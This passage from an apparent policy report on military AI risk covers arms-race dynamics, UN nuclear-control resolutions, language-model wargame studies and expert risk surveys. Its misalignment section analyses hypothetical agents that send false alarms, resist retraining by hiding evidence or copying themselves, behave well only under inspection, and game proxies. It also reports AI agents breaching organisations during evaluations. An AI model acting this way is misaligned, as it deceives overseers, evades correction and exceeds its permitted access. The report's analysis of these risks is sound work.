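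These cuts are good evidence that independent checking has weakened, but not that competition was the cause. The order covered all weapons, not only AI. It said the cuts would remove redundant functions that slowed deployment and save more than $300 million a year, and it did not mention a rival. The AI strategy is better evidence for the mechanism in the race model because it gives competition as its reason for removing barriers.

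Outsiders know much less about how China and Russia test their weapons. Simmons-Edler and colleagues reported in 2024 that both countries aimed to begin large-scale automation of their armed forces between 2028 and 2030. In October 2025, the Chinese Communist Party's proposals for the next five-year plan called for faster development of unmanned and "intelligent" combat forces. Russia announced a separate branch for unmanned systems the following month. These steps show that both countries want more autonomous weapons, but they don't show how much safety either would give up to get them.

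American leaders' claims about their country's position also weaken the case for haste. According to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026), a Russian news report, Trump told the United Nations in September that the United States was well ahead of China and everyone else in AI. In the race model, a leader with a large enough lead can take full precautions without falling behind. Hegseth could answer that a lead in commercial models is not yet a lead in fielded weapons, or that the lead would shrink if the Pentagon slowed down.

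### Is it an arms race?

Hegseth's memo uses the phrase "AI arms race", but Scharre argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that the term was wrong. Scholars usually reserve it for rivals that push each other into abnormally fast growth in military spending or forces, as Britain and Germany did with battleships before 1914. Military AI did not fit this definition because it took up less than 1% of the American defence budget at the time. Applying this argument today would require a new estimate based on current budgets.

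Scharre disputed the label "arms race" but still thought the competition was dangerous, partly because he worried that governments which believed they were in a race would cut corners on testing. Spending is a poor measure of such corner-cutting, since waiving a test costs nothing and the cuts to the Pentagon's testing office appear in its budget as a saving. The label matters, though, because it affects what governments expect of each other. In the version of the example based on Work's view, A goes early only if it thinks B is likely enough to do the same, and talk of a race makes that easier to believe.

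### Promises about nuclear weapons

Governments have been more cautious about nuclear weapons. In November 2024, China and the United States committed to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", which Scharre and Depp call a valuable first step. Britain and France promise human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". Their policy is broader because "informing" could cover early warning, whereas the American and Chinese commitment covers only the decision itself.

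The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (resolution 80/23, 2025) quotes both promises and goes further, demanding human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies saying that such systems will not start decisions on nuclear use by themselves. The Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The opponents were Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) points out that every nuclear-weapon state either opposed the resolution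 or abstained.

Britain, France and the United States all voted against the resolution after promising human control in their own words, so a no vote does not mean that a government plans to automate nuclear launches. The votes are better evidence of what governments will let others ask of them, even in a resolution that would not have bound them. News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026) reports that India, which was not among the nine opponents, told the UN in October 2026 that humans should make the decision to use nuclear weapons. Many governments accept that principle, partly because it leaves them free to use AI everywhere else in the chain.

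The United States has become less willing to discuss military AI at the UN. In 2024 it supported a broader resolution that listed an arms race, miscalculation and a lower threshold for conflict among the risks. Only North Korea and Russia voted against that resolution in committee, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. A year later the United States joined them in opposing a similar text, whose main practical step was a three-day meeting to exchange views. The Assembly passed it by 167 votes to 5. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that the United States said the resolution risked leading to "a global governance regime" with central control over the technology.

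Only the United States and Paraguay voted against a UN scientific panel on AI in February 2026. AP (2026) reported that an American diplomat said her country would not "cede authority over AI" to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. China argued for limits and cooperation at the Security Council that September, according to CNews. Russia proposed its own resolution on AI in the autumn, but it expressly excludes military uses.

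Zwetsloot and Dafoe list what an effective international norm needs: a shared definition of the problem, agreement on where to draw the lines, technical means to monitor compliance and political means to punish violations. The nuclear promises cover the final decision but do not define human control, so a president who has five minutes to approve a machine's recommendation might satisfy them. The promises also include no way to check whether a government is keeping them. Monitoring would be hard even with goodwill, because outsiders cannot easily tell how much a warning centre relies on its software.

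The newest agreement is between the United States and China, whose competition matters most. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, Washington announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel could help after a clash between automated forces if each government had some reason to believe the other's account. The dialogue might do more if officials used it to explain how they test military systems before fielding them. In the version of the example where A would rather wait, such explanations could lower A's estimate of the chance that B will go early to below 25%. But A would need evidence that B was waiting, which an explanation alone would not provide.

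## Misalignment: what wrong goals add in a military system

Hegseth's memo treats "imperfect alignment" as a smaller risk than delay. If the phrase covers AI that pursues the wrong goals, whether he is right depends on how capable the AI is and how much a government lets it control. A sonar program with the wrong goal might follow the wrong ship, but a general agent with the same flaw and access to weapons could do far more harm.

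Correction gets in the way of almost any goal that a system has yet to achieve, and more weapons, computers and communications help with most goals. In the false-alarm example, an agent reported imaginary missiles to raise Country A's readiness. Suppose A's president does not fire, and officers trace the report to the agent and decide to retrain it. Retraining would leave A's forces less ready, so an agent able to foresee this would have a reason to prevent it, even if it did not hate its operators or fear death. It might hide the evidence, copy itself to another network or wait for a crisis in which nobody dares to switch it off.

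Misalignment lacks some of the limits on the harm an accident can do. The damage potential of an autonomous weapon, in Scharre's sense, depends partly on how long a person takes to intervene. A Patriot battery cannot lengthen that time, but a misaligned agent could by concealing its actions or cutting communications. It could also look for more weapons after using the first ones. The harm would have no limit short of human extinction, which RAND thought would require deliberate action by a person or an AI.

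Misalignment also makes testing less useful. Suppose a faulty system makes a dangerous error in 1% of cases, whether or not anyone is checking. Inspectors who examine 300 cases have about a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. If a misaligned system misbehaves just as often, but only when it can tell that nobody is checking, inspectors will find nothing even if they examine 30,000 cases.

Three conditions must hold together for this to happen. The unintended goal has to extend beyond the task at hand, since an agent whose only goal was to finish today's readiness report might gain nothing by resisting retraining tomorrow. The agent has to be capable enough to outwit its operators. The operators also have to give it real control, or defer to its advice so readily that it needs none. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Military use mainly makes the third condition easier to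 meet. A civilian AI that pursued weapons would have to obtain them, whereas an armed force might give its AI weapons, and competition gives the force a reason to do so early.

### Abilities that a narrow system lacks

To resist correction, an agent has to plan, choosing steps now for their effect later. It needs a broad model of the world, because those steps involve people, networks and institutions outside the task. It also needs some awareness that people may inspect or change it, and to hide its behaviour reliably, it has to recognise when they are looking.

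A program that detects submarines by sound has almost none of this. It takes in a few seconds of sound and outputs the probability that a submarine made it. Its training data doesn't describe the people who command it, the possibility of being switched off, or the future. It could still make an error that kills people, but it couldn't behave well only during inspections, because an inspector's recordings are the same kind of input it receives at sea.

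A system can be superhuman at planning a narrow task and still have no means of turning against its operators, if they are outside the range of things it can represent and act on. The best Go programs plan better than any human, but only over positions on a board, and no sequence of moves affects the person at the keyboard. Software that assigns interceptors to incoming missiles could plan just as well while representing only tracks and launchers.

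For the same reason, giving a system a limited job does not make it narrow. A general language model that a headquarters uses only to summarise reports keeps everything it learned in training about governments, computers and people. Engineers can also build a broader system from narrow tools, for instance by letting a general agent direct a submarine tracker, a logistics planner and a messaging system. The combined system should fail an inspection for narrowness even if each tool would pass on its own.

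### A narrow system with the wrong score

One kind of wrong goal can remain even after narrowing. Developers often cannot measure what they want, so they train a system on a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that usually correlates with it. The system may then learn to raise the proxy in ways that defeat the developers' purpose.

Suppose Country B trains software to steer an underwater drone behind A's submarines. B's admirals want to know where the submarines are without alarming anyone. The engineers can't easily score alarm, so they reward hours of contact. In the simulator, a drone keeps contact for an average of six hours if it stays two kilometres back and 20 hours if it stays 200 metres back, so the software learns to follow at 200 metres. At sea, A's captain hears something close behind and reports that B may be about to sink the submarine. A already fears for its second-strike capability,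 so the report could start the crisis that B's admirals wanted to avoid.

Unlike a bad classifier, the software competently pursues a goal that nobody intended, and a more competent version would follow the submarine more closely. This is misalignment by the definition used here, but in almost every practical respect it resembles an accident. The drone has no plan against the admirals and returns when they recall it. If the engineers deduct points whenever the submarine could hear the drone, the next version will stay further back. They could have found the problem by testing if somebody had thought to include the submarine's crew in the test.

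As with DeepMind's broad definition, the label affects how much narrowing seems to reduce misalignment, but not the danger to A and B.

### The drone that did not attack its operator

A much-repeated story from 2023 seems to describe a far worse proxy failure. Willison (2023), a software developer and blogger, quoted an account of a talk at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference. According to the account, an AI-enabled drone in a simulated test had to destroy surface-to-air missile sites, and a human made the final decision on each attack. Training had taught the drone that destroying the sites was the preferred option, so it attacked the operator who kept refusing permission. In another part of the story, the drone destroyed the communication tower that the operator used to stop it.

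No such test took place. The speaker, Colonel Tucker Hamilton of the US Air Force, told the society's magazine that he "misspoke" and had been describing a "thought experiment", according to Aviacionline's *USAF official denies that AI-controlled drone has turned against its human operator*. According to the correction, which Daily Kos' *AI Drone Operator Frags Its Commanding Officer* reproduces, the idea came from outside the military and the air force had not tested any weaponised AI in this way, in reality or in simulation. Hamilton still considered the outcome plausible. The story is therefore not evidence of how drones behave, though people can still judge it as an argument.

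As an argument, the story of the drone that kills its operator depends on a strange design. Killing the operator helps the drone only if it may attack whenever no one objects. If each attack needs explicit approval, killing the operator leaves the drone unable to attack. The drone would also have to connect the operator, or the tower, with the orders that were losing it points. A general agent might work this out, but a narrow one could only find it by chance, for example if programmers had made the operator a destructible object in the simulator and the drone had flown a million practice missions. A narrow system could therefore still learn to disable its supervisor. But it could repeat only tricks that had worked in training, and its designers could remove this one by requiring permission for every shot.

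### Language models in simulated crises

General-purpose language models have much broader knowledge than any of these drones, and researchers have put them in charge of imaginary countries. The best-known experiment of this kind, now mainly of historical interest, appears in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). Each of five models played eight countries for 14 simulated days, and all five escalated. Developers had trained four of them with human feedback to follow instructions and avoid harm, and nuclear attacks made up at most about 0.2% of those models' actions in any scenario. The fifth, a version of GPT-4 without that training, chose nuclear attacks about 7% of the time, once with the explanation "We have it! Let's use it."

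Such results are hard to interpret without knowing what people would have done. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 214 national security experts with three OpenAI models in a fictional crisis with China near Taiwan. The experts advised the US president in 48 teams, and the models then simulated such teams. The game offered 21 actions, none of them nuclear. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of them about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o. The models were more aggressive in some respects, such as readiness to use a new AI weapon, but more likely than the experts to order ships to hold fire unless fired upon. Their choices did not change significantly when the researchers described every player as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath. The simulated advisers also hardly ever disagreed with each other.

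Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested newer models in a nuclear crisis. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. In each turn, both sides announced an intention and then privately chose one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to an attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The table gives the share of each model's 14 appearances in which it reached a given level or went beyond it. (A game against itself counts as two appearances.)

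| Model | Nuclear signalling | "Tactical use" | Strategic threat | Strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Press reports have confused these figures. Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises* first says that the models launched nuclear strikes in 95% of scenarios, then says that 95% of games involved nuclear signalling. It also attributes Gemini's 79% figure for tactical strikes to GPT-5.2. In the paper, at least one side reached the "tactical use" level in 95% of games, and 76% of games reached strategic threats. But Payne's "tactical use" category includes every higher step on the escalation ladder, and two of those steps are threats, one to destroy major cities and the other a final warning before a strategic strike. A side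 that made either threat without firing a weapon would still count, so the share of games with a nuclear strike is at most 95%.

Strategic nuclear war happened three times in the simulation. Gemini chose it deliberately once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, and a random accident built into the simulation escalated it to an all-out attack.

### Wrong goal, error or faithful copy?

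Some of this escalation followed from the rules. In Payne's game, the side that chose the more escalatory action generally gained territory, and a large enough gain won the game. In one scenario, players were told that whoever struck first would probably survive and that failing to act first meant certain destruction. A model that launched a nuclear strike under these conditions may have been following its instructions. The models never chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, which is less surprising in a game that punished concessions. Older wargames may have had a similar defect. Rivera and colleagues cite research by Emery which found that heavily computerised games were more likely to end in nuclear use, perhaps because the programs ignored the non-material costs of war. That would be a proxy failure in programs far simpler than a language model.

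Language models learn from human writing, and copying it probably also explains much of their tendency to escalate. Rivera and colleagues suggest that scholars of international relations have written more about how countries escalate than about how they stop. Payne notes that much Cold War strategic writing treated tactical nuclear weapons as usable. He also suggests that models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962.

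The best evidence for copying comes from *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), which collected about 380,000 answers from eight models to multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy. On questions about escalation, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31% of the time when advising North Korea, but 10% when advising the United States in the same situations. Some answers for China cited its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. A model that recommends early nuclear threats to a country whose doctrine relies on them may be describing that doctrine accurately. Jensen and colleagues warn that they cannot distinguish such accuracy from bias, and they had no human answers for comparison.

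Their results also suggest that the models are inconsistent. They asked every question five times, shuffling the order of the options, and a model gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24%, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Much of this variation is noise, which a steady goal would not produce. But noise cannot fully explain the results, because Gemini, the most consistent model on these questions, also recommended using nuclear weapons most often, though in only 1.9% of its answers.

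If noise and wording cause much of the escalation, operators should be able to reduce it with simple changes. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) tested this in a simplified version of the game with eight countries. Language models choose each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Turning it down almost to zero cut the average escalation score by 48%. Asking the model to think about de-escalation before it acted cut the score by 57% and eliminated nuclear attacks, which had averaged about 0.6 per simulation.

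Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, but their experiment gives this conclusion little support. They used one small model and ran each version ten times. With no nuclear attacks in ten simulations, the true rate could still be as high as about one in four at the 95% confidence level. Wording can also make models more likely to recommend nuclear use. When Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the state's survival was in danger and raising the option of a strategic nuclear strike, three of their eight models recommended nuclear options significantly more often, with a largest increase of about eight percentage points.

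The best candidate for a persistent goal in these studies is restraint. In Payne's games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 often recognised that it was losing and still declined to escalate, and it lost all four of those games against other models. Payne suspects that OpenAI's safety training taught it to value avoiding escalation above winning, though he cannot prove this from outside the company. OpenAI may have intended that preference, but a general who wanted to win would see a system pursuing the wrong goal. The appeals court's majority in the Anthropic case had a similar worry about overly constrained models. The restraint did not hold in games with a deadline, where GPT-5.2 reached the "tactical use" level in all of its appearances, compared with 17% in open-ended games. The deadline games also used more alarming scenarios, so the deadline may not be the only cause. Whatever the cause,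 a defence ministry that had tested the model only in open-ended games would have badly underestimated its willingness to escalate.

On balance, a mixture of obedience, copying and noise explains these studies' results better than a hidden goal does. The distinction affects which remedies would work. A ministry can rewrite a bad objective, change a prompt or reduce the randomness of a model's output, but a capable agent that hid its goal might appear to respond to these fixes while keeping it. If officers followed escalatory advice that a model had merely copied from old strategy books, the resulting war would be an accident under this report's definitions.

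Payne's games provide evidence that models can plan and deceive, which is part of what the full misalignment argument requires. When the stakes were low, Claude usually did what it had announced. In the middle of the escalation ladder, where nuclear threats and strikes begin, its actions went further than its announcements 70% of the time. All three models also made detailed predictions about their opponents. But the models were deceiving a rival in a game that allowed deception, and the game had no operator for them to disobey.

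Incidents outside the simulations show that general-purpose AI systems can exceed the limits their operators intended. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked a real company, Hugging Face, during a security evaluation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that the agents' main motive seemed to be understanding how the evaluation was scored. Anthropic also disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. None of these incidents was an attempt to seize weapons, and the breaches in misconfigured tests were partly accidental.

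A sonar classifier could not have done anything similar. But the AI agents that Hegseth's memo calls for in battle management would probably need much of the breadth that makes such behaviour possible. A rule that kept military AI narrow would have to exclude these agents.

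## What expert estimates say about each pathway's share

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how the danger from military AI divides among accident, misuse, structural risk and misalignment. Experts have estimated the probabilities of AI catastrophes and nuclear war in general, and military AI overlaps with both. These estimates narrow the possibilities a little, but they are easy to misread because some concern human extinction within a century and others concern financial losses within five years.

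### A survey from 2020

The survey whose scenarios most closely match the four pathways dates from August 2020 and is now mostly of historical interest. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent it to 135 researchers at organisations working on AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. Respondents assumed that AI had led to an existential catastrophe and estimated how likely each of several scenarios was to be the one that had happened.

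Three of the scenarios involve misalignment. AI might pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of the ones people care about, many systems might learn to seek influence and then fail catastrophically, or a single hostile system might quickly become able to dominate the world. The other two named scenarios are a war that becomes an existential catastrophe because of AI, and intentional misuse outside such a war. Respondents could also assign probability to "other scenarios".

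Each of the five named scenarios had a median of 10% to 12.5%, and "other" had a median of 20%. Yet the median total for the three misalignment scenarios was 50%, well above the sum of their separate medians. This can happen because the median of a total can differ from the sum of the medians. For example, if three researchers each give 40% to a different scenario and 5% to each of the other two, every scenario has a median of 5%, although everyone's total is 50%. Averages can be summed, so war and misuse, which averaged between 15% and 18% each, together accounted for about a third of the probability.

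At face value, these researchers attributed about half of existential risk from AI to misalignment and about a third to war and misuse. That is some evidence against ignoring either group of causes, but the estimates are a poor guide to military AI. None of the five scenarios was an accident in this report's sense. A war that began with a false alarm might have counted as "war", but the survey defined that scenario as one whose immediate cause was deliberate human action. Respondents also had to divide 100% among the scenarios, so a war with several causes could count only once, whereas attributable shares can overlap.

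The definition of an AI catastrophe was also a problem. It covered any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. One reader pointed out that this included a nuclear war in 2050 that a well-aligned AI would have prevented if anyone had built it. The surveyors had meant to include such cases, which could occur without any military AI, but they agreed that respondents might not have realised the definition covered them.

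Respondents had little confidence in their answers, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 (answers picked at random) to 6 (as certain as the odds on a fair die). Median estimates were similar across the scenarios, but many respondents held strong and incompatible opinions. Nearly all (96%) gave at least one scenario 10% or less, yet every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more.

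### The 2026 Delphi study

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is newer and covers far more risks over a much shorter period. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and then revise their answers. Of the 272 experts recruited from 37 countries, 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. The study covered 24 kinds of risk. For each one in which they claimed expertise, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the following five years.

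The experts gave estimates for two scenarios. In the "business as usual" scenario, governments and companies add no new measures against AI risks. In the other, they take pragmatic and cost-effective measures. The table gives the average probability of catastrophic harm for the six risks closest to the four pathways. The matching is approximate and is this report's own.

| Risk in the Delphi study | Closest pathway | Business as usual | With pragmatic measures |
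|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Misuse, misalignment or accident | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Misuse | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | Structural risk, partly misuse | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | Misalignment | About 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | Structural risk | 16.6% | 7% |
| Lack of capability or robustness | Accident | Over 5% | Over 5% |

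The paper's text gives no separate figure for lack of robustness, only the minimum that applied to all 24 risks. Lack of robustness was not among the five risks with the highest average severity, which suggests these experts worried less about plain failure than about weapons or competition. A risk with a low average severity can still have a substantial chance of catastrophe, so the place of lack of robustness among the six is uncertain.

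The order of the other five is also uncertain. The 95% confidence intervals for dangerous capabilities (16.9% to 26.4%) and competitive dynamics (12.0% to 21.6%) overlap. Each risk also had its own group of raters, ranging from 34 to 163 people, so some of the gap between two risks may come from differences between their raters.

With the pragmatic measures, the estimate for competitive dynamics fell by about 10 points, more than the estimates for weapons and cyberattacks did. Taken literally, this means the experts thought a race between developers or states would be easier to control than the weapons themselves. But Saeri and colleagues described the measures only briefly, so different experts may have imagined different policies. An expert who pictured an arms control treaty would expect a large effect on competition between states, while one who pictured safety tests at AI companies would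 expect little.

The study does not separate armed forces from other users of AI. Its weapons category covers both national autonomous weapons programmes and individuals who misuse commercial AI tools. Participants were uncertain even about harm that had already occurred. One wrote that AI-enhanced drones had caused between 1,000 and 100,000 additional casualties in the war between Russia and Ukraine.

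An earlier survey, *Examining the Differential Risk from High-level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022), uses terms closer to accident, misuse and structural risk. It asked experts in the public and private sectors to classify possible features of future AI by likelihood and impact. It reported increased concern about alignment failures and influence-seeking behaviour, and more uncertainty about a scenario with a single powerful agent. This supports taking misalignment seriously, but ratings of likelihood and impact are not probabilities of catastrophe and do not give each pathway's share.

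### Why the percentages do not add up to a total

Dividing each Delphi figure by the sum of the figures in the table would not give a reliable share. The first five rows total about 94%, but the sum for all 24 risks would be over 210%, since 18 had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe and the other six had more than 5%.

One reason is that the categories overlap. An AI that helps someone make a biological weapon belongs under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". "Competitive dynamics", as the study defines it, is dangerous largely because it leads developers and states to release unsafe systems, and a resulting disaster could also count under "lack of robustness".

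The chance of at least one catastrophe depends on how correlated the risks are. If all 24 risks were independent, these minimum figures would imply about an 89% chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030. If they all described the same event, the chance could be as low as 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask about the combined probability, and they warn that catastrophic outcomes are probably correlated.

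The broad definition of "catastrophic" is a larger problem here. More than a million deaths would qualify, but so would more than $100 billion in losses, a collapse of infrastructure across several countries or an authoritarian regime that nobody could remove. A computer virus about seven times as costly as WannaCry and NotPetya combined would reach the financial threshold even if nobody died.

Some experts answered in terms of money. One wrote that AI-assisted scams already cost more than $20 billion a year, which would come to $100 billion over the five years. Another, who considered the question severely flawed, pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year were out of work for a year, the loss would count as catastrophic, although most people might be better off overall. So the 21% for weapons and cyberattacks is not the chance that AI weapons will kill a million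 people. The paper does not separate the two kinds of catastrophe, so readers cannot work out a deaths-only figure from its averages.

Saeri and colleagues say their results agree with forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude. However, the platform forecast they cite concerns AI causing 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses. A global catastrophe is defined here as a million deaths, a thousand times as many, so the agreement does little to support estimates of the probability of a catastrophe that large.

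### How the ranking changes with the death toll

Better evidence on death tolls comes from the Forecasting Research Institute. Its 2022 tournament included specialists and *superforecasters*, people with a record of unusually accurate short-term predictions. They estimated the probability that AI or nuclear weapons would kill a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, and the probability that either would cause extinction, defined as a world population below 5,000. A separate survey, published in 2024, covered nuclear wars that kill more than 10 million people by 2045.

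The table shows the institute's median estimates beside the Delphi averages. The experts in each column specialize in that column's subject, so the AI and nuclear figures come from different experts. The superforecasters in the last two rows are the same people in every column.

| Threshold | By | AI, experts | AI, superforecasters | Nuclear, experts | Nuclear, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
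| 1 million deaths, $100 billion in losses or a comparable harm | 2030 | About 17% to 21.5% for the five highest figures above | No estimate | No estimate | No estimate |
| 10 million deaths | 2045 | No estimate | No estimate | 5% | 1% |
| A tenth of humanity | 2100 | 12% | 2.1% | 8% | 4% |
| Extinction | 2100 | 3% | 0.38% | 0.55% | 0.074% |

The row for a million deaths is the weakest, although it matters most for the definition of global catastrophe. No group estimated both AI and nuclear war at that threshold over the same period, so the table can't be used to rank them there. The nuclear experts' estimate of 5% by 2045 is also much lower than the roughly 16% over two decades implied by the fault-tree model's median for inadvertent war. Either one of these estimates is wrong, or the gap reflects the wide uncertainty that the model's builders reported.

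Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. Experts considered AI the greater danger at both thresholds, though they thought it was only 1.5 times as likely as nuclear weapons to kill a tenth of humanity, compared with more than five times as likely to cause extinction.

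Both groups seem to have shared RAND's view that a nuclear war would leave survivors. Dividing one row by the other gives a rough idea of how often a catastrophe of each kind would go on to kill everyone. For the experts this comes to about 25% with AI and 7% with nuclear weapons. For the superforecasters it comes to about 18% and 2%. (Ratios of medians are only approximate, since the median person may differ from one question to the next.)

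Neither column corresponds to a pathway. The nuclear figures include wars that have nothing to do with AI, and the AI figures include civilian systems and pathogens made with AI's help, as well as misaligned AI. Applying these figures to military AI would require two shares that nobody has measured: how much of the nuclear risk AI creates through accidents, misuse and structural pressure, and how much of the AI risk comes from misaligned military systems.

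Suppose, for illustration, that the first number is 20% and the second is 10%, and that both are the same at every death toll. The experts' medians would then give accidents, misuse and structural risk a 1.6% chance of killing a tenth of humanity through nuclear war, and misaligned military AI a 1.2% chance of killing as many. For extinction, misalignment would be the larger risk, at 0.3% against 0.11% for the nuclear routes. The superforecasters' medians would also put the nuclear routes ahead for killing a tenth of humanity (0.8% against 0.21%) and misalignment ahead for extinction (0.038% against about 0.015%).

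That reversal is not guaranteed. If both numbers were 20%, misalignment would lead at both thresholds in the experts' figures, though the superforecasters' figures would still reverse. The more dependable result is that misalignment gains on the nuclear routes as the threshold rises, which follows from both groups' medians as long as the two unknown numbers stay roughly constant. However, the 20% and 10% are guesses, and a military accident that ended in nuclear war might be counted in both the tournament's AI and nuclear figures.

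Estimates of existential catastrophe also put the risk from AI above that from nuclear war, and by a wider margin. In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put the risk over the next century at about 1 in 10 for unaligned AI and 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war. That is a hundredfold difference, compared with a fivefold difference for extinction in the tournament. Unlike the tournament's extinction figures, Ord's estimates also count cases in which an AI takes lasting control and people survive.

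### One estimate taken apart

Ord's figures are overall judgements. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, breaks the misalignment estimate into steps, so a reader can see where it comes from. He gave a 65% probability that advanced AI able to plan and act strategically would be feasible to build by 2070. He put 80% on strong incentives to build it, 40% on alignment being much harder than building something that merely looks good enough to deploy, 65% on serious failures, 40% on those failures growing until humans lost power, and 95% on that being an existential catastrophe. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Multiplying them gives

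0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

or about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%.

This figure covers only misaligned AI that seeks power. It excludes AI that empowers the wrong people, which is most of what this report calls misuse. It also can't be converted into a share without a matching estimate for the other pathways. If those added up to 5%, misalignment would be half of a simple total, but if they added up to 20%, it would be a fifth.

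The breakdown is still useful for thinking about armed forces. Military competition mainly affects the second step, the incentives to build such systems, and the fifth, whether they take power, since a system that already controls weapons may need less time to do so. Carlsmith set the second step at 80%, so raising it to 100% would increase the total only from about 5% to about 6%. Raising the fifth from 40% to 80% would double the total. If Carlsmith's other numbers are right, a government that wants to avoid this outcome should worry more about what it puts under AI's control than about whether it adds to the demand for AI.

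### The people who answered

All of these results depend on who took part. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people who worked or published in machine learning and received 111 responses, about 10%. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Respondents rated, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), the statement that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI. Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and industry staff 3.57.

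The least concerned of Field's respondents were also the least familiar with concepts such as *instrumental convergence*, the argument that almost any goal gives a capable AI a reason to resist correction. About 63% of all respondents had at most heard the term. Field suggests that such concepts need to be communicated better, but his evidence is equally consistent with people who already worry about AI being the ones who study the arguments. The sample also included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge.

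Respondents' professional background can affect each pathway's share of the risk as well as the total. The Astral Codex Ten post *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* broke down the 2020 survey's results by field of work. People in government and policy were slightly more concerned about war and misuse, while people in technology were slightly more concerned about failures to solve hard technical problems. The difference was perhaps 10% against 15%. Individuals disagreed by much more than that, but the difference is large compared with the gaps between the pathways' medians, so a survey with more people from policy and fewer from technology could have ranked a different pathway first.

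The Delphi panel has the same weakness. Its experts rated only the risks they claimed to know about, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such people may be unusually worried about those risks. About 20% of the 826 people they invited directly or through colleagues completed the survey, and other participants nominated themselves. Only 12 participants reported working for a government. To qualify, participants needed experience with AI risk but not with nuclear forces, even though estimating how often an officer would pass on a false alarm, or how a president would react to losing track of a submarine, requires knowledge of those forces.

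### Wording and the lack of a track record

Small changes in a question can matter as much as the choice of experts. In 2022 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 738 machine-learning researchers. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) quotes the median respondent as giving a 5% probability that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". AI Impacts also asked one group about AI causing extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, and the median was again 5%. It asked another group about the same outcome but specified that it would result from people's inability to control AI, and the median was 10%.

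The second outcome is part of the first, so it cannot be more likely. Dividing the second answer by the first to find the share due to loss of control would give 200%. Chance differences between the two groups may explain some of this, but mentioning a specific cause can also make an outcome easier to imagine and so seem more likely. The Delphi study's separate descriptions of weapons, competition and misaligned goals could have the same effect.

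AI Impacts again varied the wording in a larger survey in 2023. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome if AI could outperform humans at every task, and up to 51% did so with other wordings. The Forecasting Research Institute found a far larger effect among the public. When it gave people examples of very unlikely events and let them answer in odds, their median estimate of extinction risk fell from several per cent to less than one in a million.

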